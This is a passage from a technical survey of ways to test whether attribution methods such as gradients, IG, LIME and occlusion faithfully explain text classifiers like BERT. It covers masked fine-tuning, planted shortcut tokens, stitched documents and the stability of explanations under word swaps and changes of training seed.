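Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the repeated training by training the classifier on masked text from the start. Their masked fine-tuning changes one step of ordinary fine-tuning by masking tokens in half of each batch. For each text in that half, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random, leaving the label unchanged. The validation set, which determines when training stops, contains one intact and one masked copy of each text.

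They trained the base and large versions of RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets. Accuracy on intact text did not suffer, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. The large model failed to learn two of the bAbI tasks in up to three of five runs. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class. That guess requires no information, so the masking was clearly distorting their predictions. The specially trained classifiers did about as well as guessing the most common class.

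Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also test statistically whether the masked texts are out of distribution for the classifier. They record the range of activations on randomly masked validation texts, then mask the test texts according to an attribution method and calculate how unusual the activations are. A combined p-value below 0.05 indicates that some of the masked test texts are out of distribution. Only the classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently across the attribution methods.

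Passing the check doesn't prove that all masked texts are familiar to the model, because a statistical test can miss a difference. The check also raised some false alarms, for example on fully masked bAbI-2 texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute these to the small number of almost fully masked texts in the validation set.

With such a classifier, the erasure test needs no further training. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the attributions on the masked text, masks another 10%, and so on. The test uses the same classifier that users would run, and needs attributions only for the test texts. The table gives RACU for eight of the nine attribution methods tested. The ninth, the gradient's L1 norm, performed almost identically to the L2 norm.

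| RACU, % | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| IG, unsigned | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| IG, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because they distinguish words that support a label from words that oppose it. Masking *superbly acted* but keeping *dull* can push the classifier to the wrong label, which lowers accuracy further than masking everything. Signed and unsigned methods therefore belong in separate comparisons.

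Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that occlusion-based methods are consistently the most faithful. The SST-2 results support this, but on bAbI-2 ordinary occlusion and IG are practically tied. Occlusion also has an advantage because it scores tokens by masking them, and the test masks tokens too. Beam search goes further and looks for the masking order that gives the best test result. The success of these methods shows that they predict the effects of masking well, which is useful if the model can handle masked text. It is weaker evidence that they would rank first on a different kind of test.

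The unsigned scores are all higher than in Recursive ROAR, where IG scored 32.9% on SST and 42.0% on bAbI-2. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful as well as easier to test. But the two tests used differently trained models, and only Recursive ROAR can leak the label through retraining, so the figures don't show whether the higher scores come from better explanations or a better test.

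### Removing less

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines random masking in training with a limit on how much the test may remove. A copy of the classifier is fine-tuned on texts with up to a chosen share of their tokens missing. The same copy is used to test every attribution method, and because the masks are random, they carry no information about the label. The test then removes a random selection of the highlighted tokens, never more than that share of the text, and averages the results over many such selections. For example, if an explanation highlights 40 tokens in a 100-token text and the plan is to remove half of them, a 10% limit means the test removes 10 tokens at a time instead of 20.

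To test this, they replaced growing shares of the scores in good explanations with noise. The explanation with less noise should always do better, so the correct ranking is known in advance. For heat maps from one image method, ordinary erasure and ROAR ranked the noisy versions above the clean ones when they removed the top-scored pixels. F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. But on SST-2 and the question-answering dataset BoolQ, both F-Fidelity and an ordinary erasure test ranked the explanations of an LSTM almost perfectly. F-Fidelity therefore showed no advantage on text, perhaps because large differences in noise are too easy to detect. Differences between real methods, such as IG and DeepLift, are harder to detect.

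Another approach needs less computation because it leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras randomly set components of each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. Their soft sufficiency test keeps each component with a probability equal to the token's score, and their soft comprehensiveness test drops it with that probability. If *superbly* scores 0.8, about 614 of its 768 components remain in the first test and about 154 in the second. Two attribution methods that highlight the same words can therefore get different results if they weight those words differently, a difference the ordinary measures ignore.

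Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure rated a real explanation above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. These are clear improvements, but chance would give 50%. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because these measures set negative drops to 0, and a tie counts against the measure. Partly erased embeddings are also unfamiliar to the model, since BERT's training randomly zeroes only about a tenth of their components.

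### Controlling how much text remains

The soft measures can also favor a method simply because it gives high scores to many words and so keeps more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) studied a version of these measures that keeps or zeroes whole word embeddings. On IMDB reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for IG, and beat IG on soft sufficiency by 0.132 to 0.089.

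Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.16. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second 0.8. With π = 0.4, the first method needs α = 2, which turns its scores into 0.64 and 0.16. The second needs no change. The two methods now get the same result, as they should, because they differed only in scale.

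Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. The comprehensiveness results remained less convincing, since random scores got 0.466 on SST-2 with Mistral, more than any of the eight real methods. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Controlling the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the perturbed embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

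*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 report on a text-generating model, defines faithfulness by two conditions. Under "agreement", an attribution's scores must predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, to within a stated error. Under "validity", the model must have encountered that kind of intervention in training. The report cites masked fine-tuning as an example for classifiers and extends the idea to pre-training.

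Training with masks makes the model's outputs on masked text meaningful, but it does not stop words from interacting, so meeting the second condition does not guarantee the first. Even if the *not bad* classifier from earlier had seen plenty of masked phrases, its occlusion scores would still overstate the effect of masking both words at once.

### Can a specially trained model stand in for an ordinary one?

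Training on masked text may change which words a classifier relies on. In the ten-token reviews, a classifier trained only on intact text can ignore *liked* because *great* is always there. A classifier trained on reviews where *great* is often masked has to learn both words. Correct attributions for the two classifiers would then differ, even if both always classified intact reviews correctly.

Hase and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they evaluated explanations of both kinds of model. Their Counterfactual Training adds a second copy of each training text with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. These are some of the scores for BERT on SNLI, multiplied by 100. The Anchors method searches for a small set of words that almost always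 preserves the prediction.

| | Sufficiency (lower is better): ordinary | Specially trained | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): ordinary | Specially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |

LIME beat IG on both measures with both kinds of model, and on all five datasets in the main results. LIME and Anchors switched order on sufficiency between the two kinds of model, by more than the statistical uncertainty. Hase and colleagues point out that it is easier to find a few words that push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme, as happened with the word *did* in the reading task. A method that searches for such words can therefore score better without explaining the prediction any better.

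Only a large lead on a specially trained model is therefore reasonable evidence about ordinary models of the same type. The difference between the two kinds of model matters less for a classifier still in development, because its developers can use masked fine-tuning and then deploy the same model they test. If the classifier is already in use, they can at least compare attribution methods on it, replacing removed words with [MASK], and check whether the ranking holds when only a few words are missing.

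## Do the methods find words that are known to decide the label?

Another kind of test leaves the text intact and fixes in advance which words decide the label. A faithful method should then rank those words first.

### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues designed their test for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended reason for it. They cite BERT models trained on IMDB that largely ignore a review if it contains a rating such as *3 out of 10*. Their protocol plants a shortcut of the same kind:

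1. Add new tokens, such as *#0* and *#1*, to the vocabulary.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens set the label, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Fine-tune one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
4. Measure the accuracy of both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
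5. Score the tokens in these texts with each attribution method, and see where the planted tokens rank.

They used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** *#0* makes any text negative, and *#1* makes it positive.
- **Token in context:** *#0* and *#1* decide the label only if a third special token also appears.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first decides the label. *A dull #0 plot, but #1 superbly acted* is negative, and swapping the two tokens makes it positive.

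For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label. These decoys teach the classifier that one token is not enough to decide the label.

The datasets were SST-2, IMDB and Toxicity, a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. In all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, BERT trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate on the planted texts. Without the planted examples in training, accuracy was 50%, so the original words did not help predict these labels, and the planted tokens must have produced the correct answers.

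This check matters because a model may not follow the rule that determines the labels in its data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that the two may differ in an imperfect trained model, and uses handcrafted models with its artificial data instead of trained ones.

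Near-perfect accuracy is strong evidence that a classifier learned the planted rule, but the evidence is weaker for the token in context. Every planted text contains the third token, so a classifier that ignored it would still label them all correctly. Such a classifier would have mislabelled many decoys in training, so the trained one probably learned the full rule, but only a test on decoys could confirm this.

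### Which methods found the planted tokens?

The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked ones. If a text has two planted tokens and only one is in the top two, precision is 0.5. These are the averages for BERT, with IG and the mean gradient computed from logits:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient, mean | Gradient × input | IG, [MASK] baseline | LIME, [UNK], 3,000 samples |
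|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST-2 | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
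| Toxicity | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest scores, found nearly every planted token, and the L1 norm did equally well. The mean of the same gradient scored only between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the dataset and on whether the gradient came from the logit or the probability. Bastings and colleagues point out that another team used the mean to look for single planted tokens in SST-2 and found only 12 to 13% of them.

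LIME matched the L2 norm on single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. For the token in context on IMDB, finding both tokens meant going down to rank 97 on average in LIME's ranking, compared with rank 2 for the L2 norm.

The average ranks also suggest why gradient × input did so badly. On SST-2, it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of texts, but the token's average rank was 17. In the other 71%, the token must have ranked about 23rd on average, in texts of about 20 words. This put it at or near the bottom, as if it were strong evidence against the prediction. The mean gradient shows a similar pattern. Both methods seem to have given the token a large score but often with the wrong sign, which cannot happen with an unsigned norm. For gradient × input, a possible cause is the cancellation in layer normalisation described earlier.

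The settings of each method mattered to different degrees:

- **IG's baseline.** On the ordered pair in SST-2, precision was 0.71 with [MASK] and 0.14 with [PAD]. A zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases.
- **IG's output.** For single tokens in Toxicity, explaining the logit gave 0.70 and explaining the probability 0.28.
- **IG's steps.** With logits, going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed precision by at most 0.02.
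- **LIME's samples.** For the same Toxicity texts, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and to 1.00 with 3,000.
- **LIME's replacement token.** For the token in context on SST-2, precision was 0.88 with [UNK], 0.62 with [MASK] and 0.63 with deletion. On IMDB, deletion was slightly better than [UNK].

Bastings and colleagues suggest that [UNK] worked better than [MASK] because their fine-tuning randomly replaced some words with [UNK].

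The methods ranked differently on an LSTM. Gradient × input found the single token every time on all three datasets, whereas the L2 norm found it in 37% of the Toxicity texts. On the two-token shortcuts, the L2 norm scored between 0.50 and 0.56, as it would if it regularly found one token and missed the other. Gradient × input scored between 0.68 and 0.92, except on IMDB's token-in-context shortcut, where it scored 0.35. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

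Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The large gap between the L2 norm and the mean is unlikely to be luck, because it appeared in nine separately trained BERT classifiers. Smaller differences, such as the one between IG's 0.71 with [MASK] and 0.79 with [PAD] for the single token in SST-2, could disappear with another seed.

### Texts stitched together from several classes

Ordinary sentences can also show approximately which words should decide the label, without artificial planted tokens. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of labelled documents and joined them in groups of ten. If a classifier labels one of these hybrid documents "electronics", a method gets a point when its highest-scored word comes from a sentence about electronics.

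They also tested classifiers that read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In *the link provided by the editor above [encourages]*, an attribution method should rank the subject, *link*, highest. This test uses natural, unaltered sentences.

Their models were recurrent and convolutional networks, not transformers. These are the shares of correct top words for the LSTMs:

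| Method | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLift | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The random score is high for Yelp because it has only two classes, so many sentences in a hybrid review come from the predicted class. The L2 norm was no better than random on Yelp. LRP and DeepLift treated the LSTM's gates as fixed weights, much as some versions of LRP hold attention constant in transformers.

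LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that runs the classifier on 3,000 snippets of one to six words. It did well on hybrid documents, where single phrases reveal the topic. On the verb task it was barely better than always choosing the last word before the verb (0.66), because snippets this short often can't contain both the subject and the words that separate it from the verb.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied a similar idea to DistilBERT. They built "mosaics" of four sentences, two from a target class and two from other classes, with [SEP] between them. IMDB mosaics had only two reviews because of the model's length limit. All the sentences were ones that the classifier labelled correctly on their own. Scores for the target class should be positive in the target sentences and negative elsewhere, so

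TextFocus = (positive scores in target sentences + negative scores elsewhere) / (all scores),

where each score counts by its size and each sentence's total is divided by its length. Suppose the target sentence has positive scores totalling 3 and negative ones totalling 1, and an equally long sentence from another class has 1 and 5. The result is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
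|---|---|---|---|
| IG, [UNK] baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Mean gradient, gradient × input, DeepLift, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As a check, Mariotti and colleagues ran IG on a DistilBERT with random weights. IG's average score on SST-2 was 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained model, so its high score depends on what the classifier has learned.

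Answer keys are less reliable for stitched texts than for planted tokens. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a neutral sentence may contain no evidence. A method that correctly highlights *dull* in a mostly positive review would lose points. Both teams acknowledge this, and Poerner and colleagues argue that it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

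### Altering the labels as well as the words

A classifier may never use a cue that accompanies other good evidence for the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevent this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by first weakening the original evidence. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a classifier that uses only the original text then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Next, they alter the text to match the new label. Any classifier that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the alterations.

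For their text experiment, they set r to 0.5, so the original beer reviews carried no information about the labels. They then changed every article (*a*, *an* or *the*) to *the* in positive reviews and to *a* in negative ones. An LSTM with attention was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

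Zhou and colleagues also made a version in which only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and trained the model eleven times. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one run, all the attention fell on them, and attention would have seemed an excellent explanation if that had been the only run. This variation makes it more concerning that Bastings and colleagues relied on single runs, though it was measured for attention weights in an LSTM, not gradients in BERT.

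Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on images, where none of them consistently put nearly all of its scores on the altered regions. They also pointed out that if only positive texts contain a planted word, a classifier can recognise negative texts by the word's absence, which leaves a heat map with no word to highlight. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by planting a token for each class and keeping many texts without any planted token.

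*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses natural words as cues. It rewrites 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, so that *She loves to spend time with her favorite cat* also appears with *he* and *his*. BERT has to identify the version, and only the gendered words can help. Attribution methods located these words better when fine-tuning updated more of BERT's layers, especially the embeddings.

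That result may reflect the model as much as the methods. If BERT still associates a word for some occupation with men because of its pre-training, this benchmark counts highlighting that word as an error, even if the word did influence the output. Wilming and colleagues state that they judge explanations by the data and not by the model's behaviour.

### Why the tests favour different methods

The L2 norm ranked first for BERT in the planted-token test but near the bottom in the hybrid documents, while IG led in TextFocus after a mediocre result on planted tokens. Much of this difference arises because the planted-token test only requires a method to locate the decisive words. Hybrid documents and mosaics also contain influential words that count against the target class, and a method has to use the sign of its scores to distinguish them from words that support it. Poerner and colleagues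 attribute the L2 norm's poor results to its inability to do this.

An unsigned method cannot score well in TextFocus. In the example above, removing the signs leaves totals of 4 for one sentence and 6 for the other. The score is then 0.4 when the first sentence's class is the target and 0.6 when the other's is, which averages to 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues therefore left out the method that had done best on planted tokens and used the mean gradient, which is signed but had done badly on them.

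The targets also differ in size. A planted token is one word among 20 or 200, whereas in a mosaic a method gets credit for scores anywhere in the right sentence. IG may find the right sentence but miss its most important word. Its settings also differed between the tests. The best baseline in TextFocus was [UNK], which Bastings and colleagues did not try for IG on BERT, and DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT. LIME did well in both tests, so its results depend less on exactly what is being tested.

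Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before relying on an attribution method. The developer trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights that feature. This is more useful to a developer than a general ranking because the dry run can use the same architecture, text length and settings as the real classifier.

If the L2 norm highlights *#0*, the developer must still find out which label the token favours. Deleting the token and rerunning the classifier usually shows this for a single text, and counting the labels of training texts that contain the token shows whether the pattern is general.

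### Fainter cues and newer models

The planted tokens always decide the label, appear in a sixth of the training texts, and have no meaning from pre-training. Natural shortcuts are less consistent. For example, in the newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, the surname *Kolstad* occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) call the cues planted in earlier studies extreme and use actors' names instead. They inserted one name into a few positive reviews and another into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a model that normally generates text, to classify the reviews. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. Even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time had a measurable effect.

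Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores of the planted name with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME and their own method both separated the two better than IG did. Their method finds the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces that effect back to the tokens. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. Switching off these heads cut the accuracy loss caused by the names from 30 points to 6, which confirms that the heads carried much of the effect. But they developed the method by studying this very shortcut, so it had an advantage in the comparison. They also used absolute scores, which again don't show which class a name supports.

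For newer encoders, the nearest evidence comes from a test with the opposite design. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, gave BERT and ModernBERT sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no word or position could predict anything. They trained each model with ten seeds and recorded where the top-scored token fell. Without any bias, it should fall equally often in each position. They measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, here for three artificial datasets:

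| | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| IG | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |

The plain gradient was the most biased towards certain positions in five of the six cases. ModernBERT usually had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal these biases.

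The models may cause some of the bias, since they could react to a position without becoming more accurate. But Kamp and colleagues attribute part of it to the methods, because these disagreed about the same models. The gradient can therefore be very good at finding a strong cue and still highlight the start of a text when there is no cue. A developer who sees a word at the top of the map should first check that the classifier performs better than chance.

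All these tests involve cues that a heat map can show. A classifier may also rely on a text's length or on how many words two sentences share, which are not properties of any single token. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts without highlighting words. A language model proposes patterns as small programs that return true or false for each text, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a label. The method then makes minimal edits that remove the pattern without changing the text's true label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts. When a confirmed pattern consists of particular words, it could also be used to test whether attribution methods find words known to affect the prediction, with cues that occur naturally in the data.

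## Do explanations stay stable when the text or the model changes slightly?

If a developer changes *film* to *movie* in a review, or retrains the classifier with a new seed (the random starting point of a training run), the label usually stays the same. Most people would expect the heat map to stay roughly the same too. When it doesn't, the cause may be the attribution method, the text or the model. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random masks, so their scores vary even if the text and model stay the same. Gradients, IG and LRP use no random draws, so any change in their scores comes from the text or the model.

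### Measuring how much an explanation changed

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the first formal measure in 2018, a ratio that captures local sensitivity. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write it as

S(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where φ(x) is the vector of scores for input x, and the maximum covers inputs x′ close to x that receive the same label. If a synonym swap moves a text's embeddings by a distance of 1.5 and its scores by 0.3, the ratio is 0.2. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten, so it can't fairly compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

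Studies of text therefore usually compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the change in rank of word i and n is the number of words. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a method ranks the words of *dull plot but superbly acted* in the order *superbly*, *dull*, *acted*, *but*, *plot*. After a swap of *dull* for *boring*, the new word comes last and the other four keep their order. The squared changes in rank add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. In a short text, one word can lower the correlation a great deal, even if nothing happened to the rest of the explanation.

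The comparison also requires matching each word to its counterpart. This is easy when one word replaces another, but the tokenizer may split the new word into more pieces than the old one. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, merge the pieces back into words before comparing. They tried averaging the pieces' scores, but scores with opposite signs diluted the result. They instead give the word the score with the largest absolute value and keep its sign. For example, a word whose pieces score 0.5 and −0.4 gets 0.5, while averaging would give 0.05.

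Insertions, deletions and changes of word order make explanations harder to compare. A free paraphrase such as *The acting is superb, though the plot is dull* shares only some words with the original, so researchers must ignore the other words or match phrases by hand. Most experiments avoid this problem by allowing only word swaps, so their results may not hold for looser rewording.

### Swapping words for near-synonyms

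Sinha and colleagues looked for swaps that keep the label but change the explanation as much as possible:

1. Rank the words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction.
2. Starting with the top word, try up to 50 near-synonyms. Discard any that change the label or the part of speech, or that move the sentence too far from its original meaning according to a separate language model.
3. Explain each remaining candidate and keep the one whose scores differ most from the original scores.
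4. Repeat with the next word, up to half the words in the text.

For comparison, they also picked a candidate at random. The table gives the average rank correlation between IG scores before and after the swaps on SST-2. The last model is a BERT they trained to resist misleading word swaps.

| Words changed | DistilBERT: selected | Random | RoBERTa: selected | Random | Hardened BERT: selected | Random |
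|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

SST-2 sentences have about 19 words on average, so the top row usually involves a single swap. A random swap lowers DistilBERT's correlation from 1 to 0.80, and the search lowers it by another 0.15. More than half of the loss therefore comes from ordinary rewording. The hardened BERT had the least stable explanations, so resistance to misleading swaps does not guarantee a stable heat map. There are no results for an ordinary BERT, so it is unclear whether the extra training made its explanations less stable.

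The true correlations are probably somewhat lower, because Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as 0. For example, correlations of 0.5 and −0.3 average 0.1, but counting the negative one as 0 raises the average to 0.25. However, the set of most important words changed less than the full rankings. After a selected swap of up to 10% of the words, 77% of the words in the top half of DistilBERT's rankings stayed there, compared with 81% after a random swap and 50% by chance.

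LIME gave similar results, with correlations for DistilBERT of 0.64 for selected swaps and 0.79 for random ones. These figures include LIME's own sampling noise, which must have been considerable with only 500 altered copies per text. The search increases the effect of this noise because it selects the most different of many explanations, which tends to pick those that differ by chance. Running LIME twice on the unchanged text would have shown how much of the drop in correlation was noise.

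Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar search on five datasets and six kinds of model, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They define the robustness of an explanation by its worst case:

r = 1 − max d(φ(x′), φ(x)), with d = (1 − Pearson correlation)/2,

where x′ is any permitted rewording with the same label. A robustness of 0.5 therefore means that the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. No search can try every rewording, so the true worst case may be lower than the reported value.

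The search changed up to 40% of the words and lowered the correlation more than random swaps did for every model and method. For gradients and IG, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others. Swaps chosen for one model or method also affected others, though less strongly. In one news headline, three swaps brought the correlation between IG scores down to −0.07, while the probability of the class "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

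But one of those swaps replaced *rumsfeld* with *clinton*. It is reasonable for a classifier to treat two politicians differently, so the explanation could be expected to change. Some of the search's most frequent replacements were also poor synonyms, such as *cinematographic* for *movie*, *whopping* for *great* and *goldman* for *reuters*. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.7 in most cases, so such a score evidently does not rule out these errors. The texts in Sinha and colleagues' study also became less natural. For DistilBERT on SST-2, their average perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, rose from 131 to 287.

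A follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), uses a language model to choose replacement words based on the surrounding text. It reports lower robustness than earlier searches found, so the poor synonyms were not the only reason the explanations were unstable.

### Comparing the explanations of different sentences

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (April 2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues appear to measure stability under paraphrase more directly. They computed SHAP scores for sentences from SST-2, replaced 20% of the words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and computed the scores again. For BERT on the test set, their stability score fell 14%, from 0.110 to 0.095 (t-test, p = 0.021).

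The score is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of two different sentences with the same label:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u and v are their lists of SHAP scores. It never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. The cosine matches scores by position, so it is high only if the important words happen to stand in the same places. Suppose that *Superb acting throughout* has scores of (0.9, 0, 0) and *The plot shines* has (0, 0, 0.9). Their cosine is 0, although each explanation may be correct and perfectly stable. This probably explains why the scores are so low even before paraphrasing.

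The measure can also miss a complete reversal of the explanations. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every attribution score in every sentence, the stability score would stay the same, because (−u) · (−v) = u · v.

Sampling noise may account for part of the drop. Sakib and colleagues used 100 model calls per explanation, compared with about 2,000 in some other studies, and they acknowledge that noise in the explainer affects their score. If the synonyms split into more tokens than the original words, the same 100 calls had to cover more tokens, which would have made the estimates noisier. The t-test cannot distinguish this noise from a real change in the explanations. It also assumes independent observations, but each sentence belongs to many pairs.

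They conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrase than those of the larger models, but DistilBERT's score on the same test fell 23%, from 0.0061 to 0.0047, a larger relative drop than BERT's. A better design would match the words in each sentence to those in its paraphrase, correlate their scores, and compare the result with a second run on the original.

### Two seeds, two explanations

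In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) varied the model instead of the text. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same pre-trained encoder, data and settings, but used a different random seed to initialize the classification layers on top. The two models in each pair agreed on 88 to 98% of labels, depending on the dataset and encoder.

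One SST-2 review calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both BERT models labelled it positive. By the plain gradient, the first model's top words included *substance*, *coloring* and *movie*, while the second model's included *suspense*, *heart* and the two pieces of *deftly*. Only *at* and *yarn* appeared in both lists. Zafar and colleagues compared such lists with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap used for the medical abstracts above. These are the averages for the top 25% of tokens, over four encoders and four datasets:

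| | Two seeds | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An index of 0.56 means the lists share about 72% of their tokens. Two random lists would share about 25%, which gives an index of roughly 0.14.

Zafar and colleagues treat the differences between seeds as a failure of the methods, citing Sundararajan and colleagues' principle that two models with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. But that principle covers only models whose outputs agree on every possible input, and these pairs did not agree on every label. IG satisfies the principle because it depends on the model only through its gradients, which are the same if the outputs are the same everywhere. The different IG scores therefore prove that the two models in a pair differed somewhere between the baseline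 and the text.

Changing the training seed can affect explanations more when a class is identified by a missing word than by a present one. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different seeds and explained their predictions with LRP. In their simplest task, ten-word sentences of one class contained *John* and those of the other contained *James*. All the models they compared were 100% accurate, and their explanations were almost identical. When a random word replaced *James*, the models could recognise the second class only by the absence of *John*. The stability measure for that class fell to about 0.7 because no word in the text was the reason for the label.

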